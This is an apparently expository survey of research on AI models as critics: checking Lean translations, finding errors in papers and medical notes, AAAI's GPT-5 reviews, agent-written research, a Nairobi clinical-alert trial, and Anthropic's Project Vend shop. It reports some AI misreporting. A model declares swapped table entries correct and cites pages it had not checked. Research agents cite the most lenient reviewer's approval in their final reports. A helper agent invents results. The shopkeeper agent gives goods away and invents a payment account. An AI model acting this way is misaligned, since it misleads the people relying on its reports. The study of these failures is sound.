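Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a different approach on a larger scale. Their system translates competition problems into formal statements for Lean. One model then compares each translation with the original and lists anything missing, wrong or added, and another makes repairs. In a typical fault, the original problem is to find the smallest number with some property, but the translation states only that such a number exists. Lean accepts the translation as a well-formed statement.

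On 300 problems without solutions attached, repairs based only on Lean's error messages produced well-formed statements 95.7% of the time. But only 42.7% of the translations were both well-formed and judged faithful by a separate model. Adding the comparison with the original raised this to 50.3%. When the translating model also had a written solution, the comparison raised the figure less, from 75.0% to 77.3%. Hirtz and colleagues found that the judge often rejected legitimate translations because they didn't state the answer explicitly, so 50.3% is probably too low.

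With written solutions available, the system's own checker approved 93.7% of the final translations, while the outside judge approved 77.3%. A high approval rate from the checker was expected, because the system keeps revising translations until the checker approves them. The checker agreed with human annotators 71.1% of the time on 45 translations chosen to include many subtle faults, but 85.7% and 88.8% of the time on two larger public sets.

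These methods also work only if the text they start from is correct. Listing the possible readings could have helped Aletheia with a word like "convolution", because a model can list both meanings if it has learned them. But the website's wording of problem 75 had only one reading, so listing readings would not have helped, and a faithful translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake.

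## Errors in scientific papers

A reviewer can judge a proof by its argument alone. Most scientific papers also contain measurements, pictures and statistics, and they claim to have found something that other researchers will want to know. Their reviewers have to look for mistakes in the working and also judge whether the experiments were the right ones and whether the result matters. Mistakes in the working are easier to test for because someone can list them.

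### Errors that the papers' own authors admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers containing 91 real errors. They started with a collection of 14,000 withdrawn papers and with PubPeer, a website where readers anonymously point out flaws in published research. They kept an error only if the complaint named a specific place in the paper, a reader could see the fault from the paper alone, and the original authors had acknowledged it. Those authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32.

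SPOT includes only errors that are visible in the paper itself, which excludes most context errors, such as images copied from another paper or mistakes visible only in the raw data. Of the 91 errors, 37 are wrong equations or proofs, 27 are reused or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between numbers in the text, tables and figures. Four concern statistics and three mislabelled materials. Only two concern the design of an experiment, so SPOT provides little evidence about research judgement.

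Each model received a whole paper, on average about 13,000 tokens of text and 18 images, and had to list every error in it. The best results were:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The precision figures need some care, because Son and colleagues counted any report that wasn't on their list as a false alarm. The numbers for o3 imply three or four reports per paper, while the average paper has only 1.1 listed errors. At that rate, even a model that found all 91 errors would have had a precision of about 30%. Some of the extra reports could have been real errors that nobody had recorded. When experts checked a few withdrawn papers for this, they found one such case, in which Gemini reported a surface area in square centimetres that should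 have been in square metres. So most of the extra reports were probably false alarms, though the sample was very small.

Detection rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the kind of error. The model best at checking equations and proofs, o3, found 62.6% of the faulty ones in at least one of four attempts. It found none of the duplicated images, although noticing that the same picture appears twice requires no training in biology. GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, found 44.4% of the duplicated images and under 5% of the faulty equations.

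Which errors o3 found also depended partly on chance. A single run found 18.4% of the errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8%. Four runs would have found no more than one run if o3 always found the same errors, and about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴) if it had an 18.4% chance of finding each error on every run. The actual figure is in between, which suggests that o3 found some errors repeatedly and others almost never.

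One of o3's false alarms was a contradiction it reported in a paper about porous materials that chemists make with the help of a strong acid. The paper gives the best acid concentration as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, but its recipes use 0.2. The lower range is the acid's concentration in the final mixture, while 0.2 is its concentration before the chemist adds it. If one millilitre of the acid goes into a mixture that totals 20 millilitres, its concentration falls to 0.01, which is within the range. The paper doesn't include this calculation, much as the proofs that Sun's agent wrongly rejected didn't state their conventions.

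The models could also flag the wrong part of a paper. In a withdrawn mathematics paper, both o3 and Gemini flagged only Section 3, the one part that the real gap did not affect.

### Shorter work with a wrong answer at the end

The same o3 model did much better on *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. The collection contains worked solutions to hard questions in science, mathematics, programming, medicine, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts wrote the flawed solutions for science, and models wrote those for mathematics. A critic has to say whether each solution is correct and, if it isn't, what is wrong with it.

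On the science questions, o3 identified the right error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions. On the mathematics questions, the best model did so in 87.4%. An answer counted as right only if it identified the first error in the solution, and people can disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Even when Recchia and colleagues showed o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the experts' in only 78.5% of the science cases, so some of its apparent misses were probably disagreements of this kind.

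For the plain verdict of correct or flawed, Recchia and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The F1 score here measures how well a critic recognizes correct solutions, so recall is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The best F1 on the science questions was 0.80, but half of those solutions were correct, so a critic that accepted everything would score 0.67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The share of errors that a model names is a better guide to what it can find.

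Length probably explains part of the gap between 69% here and 21% on SPOT, since a worked solution is much shorter than a paper. Another likely reason is that most flaws in this collection lead to a wrong final answer. A critic can solve the problem, see that its answer differs, and then look for the step that caused the difference. Nobody can do that with a new research result, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

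One of the programming tests supports this explanation. The critic had to say what was wrong with an argument about whether a program was correct. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model found the flaw 76.8% of the time. In another version, the argument reached the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, someone might correctly call the late-fee program faulty but blame its list of months for having only eleven entries, when it has twelve. The best model explained these flaws only 40.1% of the time. Human experts did worse, at 26.4%, so the low scores may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as the flaw.

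### Errors planted in conference papers

SPOT tested models from early 2025. Later that year, the AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI research, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to review papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. The team behind the system also tested it on planted errors, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe. A model edited papers that the conference had accepted the year before, making 783 changes, each meant to damage one aspect of a paper. The team then compared its system with a single general request for a review. The shares of planted errors found were:

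| Aspect damaged | General request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story: the problem and the claimed contribution | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation: experiments and comparisons | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system examines the five aspects one at a time. It can run code to check the evaluation and correctness, and search the web to check the significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. The improvement seems to be another benefit of asking pointed questions, though the tools and extra rounds of work may account for some of it.

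Errors concerning a paper's significance were the hardest to catch under both methods. The system's stage for detecting them found 82 of 154, but the final review mentioned only 69, so it omitted at least 13 that the system had already found.

The recall figures of 21% on SPOT and 64% on the AAAI test don't show how much models improved within a year, because the tests use different kinds of errors. A model generated the AAAI errors and could only do so by changing a passage of text, while SPOT uses errors that researchers overlooked in their own work. The AAAI test also covers a single field and doesn't measure precision. GPT-5 may well be a much better critic than o3, but a fair comparison would need both to review the same papers. Testing newer models on SPOT could also be unfair, because their training data may include the retraction notices. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024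 onwards to avoid this problem with the models they tested.

### A model reviews 22,977 papers

The conference used the system on all 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each paper received one review from the model and at least two from people. The conference clearly labelled the model's review, which gave no score or recommendation. The model's reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper.

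Authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them then rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), in 5,834 survey responses. The model's reviews scored higher than the human reviews on six of the nine points compared. Their largest lead, 0.67, was for accurately identifying technical errors. They also scored higher for raising points that respondents hadn't considered (by 0.61) and for suggesting improvements to the research design (by 0.49).

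However, respondents thought the model's reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (a difference of 0.38), contain technical errors of their own (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). CriticGPT likewise found more errors but also made more mistaken complaints.

In 320 written comments on the pilot, the most common complaint was that the model judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. One author described "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". The ratings show this weakness less clearly. The questionnaire asked whether a review accurately conveyed the paper's significance and impact, but this wasn't one of the three points on which the model did worse. Still, 49.4% of the reviewers and their overseers agreed that the model had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

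GPT-5's trouble judging novelty may have come partly from missing information. Its training data ended in September 2024, about a year before it reviewed these papers. It could search the web, but its instructions were to disregard preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. AI researchers often learn of new work from preprints, so a human reviewer who followed the field might know that somebody had already posted the same idea.

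The survey is limited because it recorded only the opinions of people who chose to answer. Authors favoured the model more strongly than reviewers did, perhaps because its reviews couldn't recommend rejecting their papers. Nobody checked whether the technical errors that respondents said the model had found were real. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and overseers said that a model's review had changed their view of a paper.

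### Two papers that agents wrote

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research judgement using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet been made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Authors from the original teams then reviewed the results.

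One question was how to build a detector that warns when a prediction model's input data have changed in character. The agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on the basis of data it had altered artificially. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, though it had used only about 40% of its budget for model use. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, gave it 1 out of 6 and called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that nothing will work.

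The other question was which personas language models can adopt and how well people can control them. David Africa reviewed the paper on this question and gave it 2 out of 6. He thought the experiments were bizarre and the main character traits seemed hand-picked. The text had so many qualifications that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done.

The agents had no such trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. They were also good at catching some technical errors. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, found the problem before it reached the final paper.

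Automatic reviewers had noticed many of the problems. Each agent could request a review from a separate model that saw only the finished paper, and these reviews never recommended acceptance. One called the traits "hand-picked". Another objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that a detector of this kind has no advantage, which is very close to Nguyen's point. But the reviews listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the objections similar weight. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

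Both agents also had access to outside reviewing tools. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were far less favourable, but both agents cited the Stanford tool's recommendation in their final reports.

The models identified several errors of judgement but misjudged how serious they were. The agents' own reviewers mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. The AAAI respondents' complaint about minor issues and the problems that dropped out of the final AAAI reviews also suggest difficulty in judging seriousness. An experienced researcher might have picked out from the agents' reviews the one or two objections that justified rejection.

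Both papers were poor, so the experiment doesn't show that the automatic reviewers could tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and several possible sources of bias. The human reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But when the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent showed many of the same faults.

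*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in much smaller tasks. GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 95% of open-ended questions that required describing a data set, but only 53% of those about cause and effect. The stronger models usually identified the relevant variables but often chose the wrong analysis or drew an invalid conclusion. The tasks tested doing research rather than reviewing it, and a model might recognise a badly chosen analysis even if it would have made the same choice itself.

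### Swapped rows in a table

The results so far mostly suggest that models are better at finding technical mistakes than at judging what matters. One exception is o3's failure to notice duplicated images, and a trial from autumn 2024 produced a larger one. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was part of a review of the literature on health in town planning. A researcher had copied passages from each document into a table, with one row per document and columns for details such as strengths, weaknesses and opportunities. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten of the documents, in two batches of five, and asked it to check the corresponding rows. It described the work as accurate and suggested 53 changes, of which the team thought 12 might be useful.

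The team then planted 39 errors in the table and told the model to compare it carefully with the documents. It found two: one of the ten wrong publication dates and one of the four random sentences. The team had also swapped the contents of two columns and of some rows, which left wrong entries in 40 cells. The model caught none of these and reported that the entries were correct, citing page numbers in support.

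The model had the documents, so missing context can't explain this result. It also didn't need experience to detect that a passage in one document's row came from a different document. Stewart-Evans and colleagues infer that the model compared the table with its sources inconsistently and only to a limited extent.

They don't discuss why a swap would be especially easy to miss, but an invented example suggests a reason. Suppose two libraries have each reported what happened after they stopped charging late fees, and somebody swaps their results:

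| Library | Correct entry | Entry after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Late returns fell from 12% to 7% | Late returns fell from 30% to 21% |
| Southfield | Late returns fell from 30% to 21% | Late returns fell from 12% to 7% |

Each misplaced entry is the right kind of statement, has a believable size, and appears in one of the reports. The column still contains the same entries, so its average is unchanged. A critic that only checks whether an entry looks like a finding about late fees will accept it. To catch the error, the critic has to open Northfield's report and look for the numbers.

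A random sentence, by contrast, can look out of place to someone who hasn't opened any of the documents, which may be how the model caught one. But it accepted the other three, so plausibility can't fully explain the errors it missed.

A page number can be plausible in the same way, since a model can cite a page without having looked at it. For two of the random sentences, the model cited pages in documents that did not contain them. A reader of its report would have taken the page numbers as a sign that it had checked.

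Newer models may make fewer citation errors. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of GPT-5's conference reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. The check confirmed that the cited works exist, but not that they support the reviews' claims about them. The table trial used only ten documents and one model, which is now old, and the team didn't repeat it to see how much the results varied.

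An ordinary program could have caught the swapped rows, because the researcher had copied the passages word for word. It could search each document for the passages in its row and flag any that were missing, allowing for line breaks. It would not catch the swapped columns, because those passages still come from the right document. A reviewer has to understand a passage to notice that a strength is listed as an opportunity, and even then two careful readers might classify it differently.

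## Errors in medical notes and patient care

A language model can check a medical note for contradictions and for conflicts with medical knowledge. Checking the care is harder, because the model has to judge whether the patient got the right diagnosis and treatment, usually from the note alone. A reviewer who doubts an entry in a table can open the original document, but a medical note summarises a patient, who may have gone home by the time anyone reviews it.

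### Errors planted in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models check medical notes for errors. Its dataset has 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one wrong sentence. The error may be in the diagnosis, the next step, the treatment, the drug, or the organism named as the cause of an infection.

Most of the texts come from exam questions for doctors. An annotator wrote one of the question's wrong answers into its description of a patient, as if a doctor had made that decision. The other 488 are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students changed a term in half of them, and each change had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

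That rule makes the answer key more reliable, but it also excludes any error that leaves the note consistent. Every error planted in the hospital notes therefore contradicts something else in the same note, though a reader may need medical training to see the contradiction.

In one of the exam texts, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A narrowed valve normally causes an audible murmur, but the next sentence records that he has none. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Both doctors who took the test corrected the diagnosis, and so did four OpenAI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the same conflict but changed the other sentence, so that the note recorded a murmur. The other findings in the note could have shown which sentence was wrong.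 In a clinic, an unsure doctor could also have listened to the man's chest again.

The simplest task in the benchmark is to say whether a note contains an error. About half of the 925 test notes do, so guessing would be right about half the time. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, repeated the test with newer models. The table combines their results with the original ones:

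| Reviewer | Exam-style notes | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 72.9% | 57.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025), original prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 (2025), rewritten prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

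The two 2024 models had nearly the same accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. The published figures imply that o1-preview found about 95% of the planted errors, more than either doctor, but also reported an error in about 280 of the 450 correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged only about 100 of the correct notes, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

With the original prompt, GPT-5 did no better than o1-preview had a year earlier. Myles and colleagues then had a model revise the prompt. The model read GPT-5's answers on practice notes, together with the real errors and their corrections, and rewrote the instructions to prevent similar mistakes. The new prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, which brought it close to the better doctor's. Accuracy on the hospital notes rose by 15 points, even though all the practice notes were exam-style. It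 was still lower than both doctors' accuracy on those notes.

GPT-5's medical knowledge didn't change, so much of its original shortfall must have come from how it was asked. Some of the gain could also come from learning what this benchmark's annotators count as an error. The two doctors are also a rough standard, because they read only 569 of the 925 notes and sometimes disagreed with the answer key. In one note, a woman with fatigue, heartburn and a low blood count gets a stool test, but the correct answer in the key was a camera examination of her stomach. One doctor accepted the note, and the other objected instead to a missing follow-up of an old cervical biopsy.

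The newer models in the table all date from 2025, so current models may score higher. *MedErrBench* (2026) points out that *MEDEC* covers only one language and leaves out many types of medical error.

### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

A critic that reads notes while the patient is still in the clinic might improve the care itself. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied such a critic at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and who treat problems ranging from ear infections to chest pain.

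Whenever a clinical officer completed an important part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medications, Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review everything entered so far. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician could ignore, or, for a serious concern, a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still made every decision. The prompt included Kenyan treatment guidelines and information about Penda, which supplied some of the context that a general model would lack.

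Penda had to decide how readily the tool should interrupt. An early version raised so many red alerts over missing details of the patient's history that Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't do. Some false alarms remained, and one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

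Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. To measure errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%).

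Korom and colleagues also put the benefit at one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. So even with the tool, the physicians found treatment errors in nearly half of visits.

A green result from the tool was only weak evidence that the care was good. The physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last result for treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. For the choice of tests, the colours had no clear relation to the physicians' ratings. The physicians found errors in 30.7% of the green visits and 29.4% of the red ones, though there were few red ones.

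The physicians also judged the visits from written notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the group without it. Some of the improvement could therefore be better record-keeping, because a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would look careless to a rater. The largest reduction, 31.8%, was in history-taking errors, where this problem is probably worst. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

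Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Other outcomes were no clearer. Patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had expected to leave with medicine. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

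### What clinicians did with the warnings

An alert prevents an error only if someone acts on it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved in both groups, since the tool also ran for clinicians who couldn't see its output. In the first weeks, the share was about equal in the two groups, at 35% to 40%, so showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4.3%, which could be due to chance.

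Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts and stayed at 40% in the group that could not. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it. The model stayed the same throughout, and most of the change came from how people used it, along with some improvements to the prompts and software.

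Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. The tool had produced red alerts in both cases. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated during the first weeks, when alerts didn't always appear. Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw them.

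*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial of patient outcomes at Penda, using almost the same tool. Between April and July 2025, the trial randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no significant effect, though its results don't rule out a modest benefit.

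Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records and again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group with the tool. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians received no extra incentives to act on the alerts.

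Ignored warnings may explain part of the lack of effect on patients, but probably not all of it. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so even a perfect critic could have improved that figure only slightly. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Harm from missing advice

Medical advice can do harm by what it leaves out, such as a test or a warning, as well as by what it recommends. (Song's reviewer found few of the omissions planted in technical documents.)

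*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured harms of omission and harms of commission separately. Its 100 cases were based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less counted as a harm of commission. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out a standard antibiotic would be a harm of omission, and recommending opioids for the pain would be a harm of commission.

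A score of 9 or 1 marks a severe harm (weight 24), 8 or 2 a moderate one (weight 8), and 7 or 3 a mild one (weight 1). Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one of each severity, and a model recommends only the moderate and mild ones. It has covered two of the three actions, but its weighted recall is only (8 + 1) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1), or 27%, because the missing action has the largest weight.

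Advice from 20 general models and four tools built for doctors could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four medical tools, which look up articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than even the worst system's.

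These are risks to a patient whose doctor treats the advice as complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted a step as missing when the model's answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. The benchmark could also have missed some omissions, because its list of possible actions came from eight language models, and a step that none of them proposed probably couldn't count as missing.

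*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance with a different test. All six models it tested scored higher for harm by omission than by commission. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for omission and 0.16 for commission, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09. Opus also did the scoring, so its own result, the lowest for omission, calls for some caution.

A second reader can catch some omissions. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's advice, the advice improved if a strong model made the final revision, but some combinations of models made it worse. Review by a different model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

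In a randomised study, 101 general doctors wrote plans for six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4. Access improved their plans, but the doctors often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. Adding all of the model's suggestions to these doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved, so the doctors had evidently included steps that the model missed.

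### A cough that nobody wrote down

Sometimes the evidence that a critic needs is not in the record at all. The following note, which is invented, is an example:

> Woman, 81. Day 4 of antibiotics for pneumonia in the lower right lung. No fever for 48 hours. Pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level normal. Alert. Cough improving. Eating and drinking. Plan: change to antibiotic tablets and discharge home today.

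The note is consistent, and the plan fits the usual guidelines, which allow a patient to go home once her vital signs are stable and she can swallow tablets. But on the morning round, this patient coughed every time she sipped her tea. The doctor saw this and assumed the cough was left over from the pneumonia. If some of the tea is going into her lungs, the same problem may have caused the pneumonia and could soon cause another. Somebody should test her swallowing before she leaves.

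A critic could catch the error if the note included one more line, "coughs each time she drinks". Textbooks link coughing on drinks to this kind of pneumonia, so the plan would conflict with public medical knowledge. Her older records might also help. Two earlier infections in the same part of the lung, or a past stroke, would be a good reason to ask about her swallowing, though they wouldn't show that she had a problem with it. Without any of these facts, a critic could object only by guessing.

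Writing the extra line in the note would still take judgement. Nearly everyone with pneumonia coughs, so the difficult part is noticing that this patient coughs after drinking, and someone has to do that before it can be written down. A nurse who has looked after many such patients may watch for it without having decided to.

After the test, a therapist might recommend thickened drinks, which many patients dislike, and an 81-year-old may prefer to accept the risk and enjoy her tea. A critic could list the options, and would do so better if it knew how she lived and what she had said she wanted. But somebody still has to talk to her, judge whether she understands the risk, and decide how far to press her.

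A critic can prompt people to look for missing information. AI Consult showed red alerts when vital signs were missing, and key details were missing from the history less often when clinicians had the tool. A hospital could use its critic to prompt staff to check, before any elderly patient with pneumonia goes home, whether anyone has watched the patient drink. That would take staff time for every such patient, including the many who swallow normally, and someone at the bedside would still have to find the answer.

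Michigan Public (2026) reports a later case from Nairobi, in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the problem on any other day. The tool worked from what clinicians typed, so it couldn't have detected the whoosh itself, but it could have prompted her to examine the child more closely or helped her interpret what she found.

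A doctor who read only the note about the 81-year-old would surely also have sent her home, so the miss is no evidence that models are worse reviewers than doctors. The Penda study offers some support. In three of the 12 safety reports, Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool could not have changed the outcome, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or because the patient had left before care was complete. The physicians who rated visits were also limited to the record. Specialists who reviewed the cases for *NOHARM* found that 61% needed small changes to the recommendations or extra details about the patient, though this figure doesn't separate the two.

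None of these studies tests the reply directly. To do that, a second clinician would have to examine each patient, so that researchers knew which notes had left out something important. Doctors and models would then have to review the same notes. *MEDEC* gave doctors and models the same notes, but every error in its hospital notes had to contradict the rest of the text.

The reply also compares the model with a doctor who cannot see the patient, but doctors on a ward usually can. A doctor who doubts this discharge can walk to the bed and ask the woman to take a sip of water. If a hospital replaced that visit with a model's review of the note, it would lose the chance to find the problem, even if the model read notes as well as any doctor.

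## A shop run by one model and supervised by another

In most of the studies so far, a critic reviewed finished work and a person decided what to do about its comments. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Eventually a second model had authority over the first and could refuse its requests.

### The first shop

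Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase, in which the shopkeeper had no supervisor. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

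Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But the shop lost money. These were its main mistakes:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.
- An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without any research and sold cubes for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.
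- It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free.
- It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it put a type of citrus fruit up from $2.50 to $2.95.
- It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.
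- For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that it had made up.

When almost all of a shop's customers are staff, a staff discount lowers the price for nearly everyone. Suppose the shop buys a drink for $2.00 and lists it at $2.50. An employee pays about $1.88 after the discount, so the shop loses about 12 cents on each drink it sells to staff.

The criticism in this phase came from customers, and Claudius tended to agree with it without changing what it did. After one customer mentioned the free Coke Zero, Claudius went on selling its own. When an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius called this "an excellent point" and later announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It expected better instructions and tools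 to fix many of the problems.

### A manager called Seymour Cash

Anthropic's follow-up that December, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the many changes that Anthropic and Andon Labs made at once for the second phase. They moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before it ordered anything. Its inventory list now always showed what each item had cost. Another agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other branded goods, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

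Claudius also got a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Anthropic wanted Cash to press Claudius to perform and to stop it from giving so much away. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. The same message gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. Cash had miscalculated the gap, which was really $12,350.80.

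After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently. But it approved about eight times as many, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

A refund can cost more than the discount it replaces. Suppose the shop pays $6 for an item and sells it for $10. A 20% discount cuts the profit from $4 to $2, but if the shop refunds the full price and the customer keeps the item, it loses $6. Anyone who counted only discounts would have thought Cash was doing well. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash's management.

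Fixed procedures worked better. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that keep employees from repeating old mistakes. Clothius helped too, perhaps because the two agents had clearly separate jobs. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

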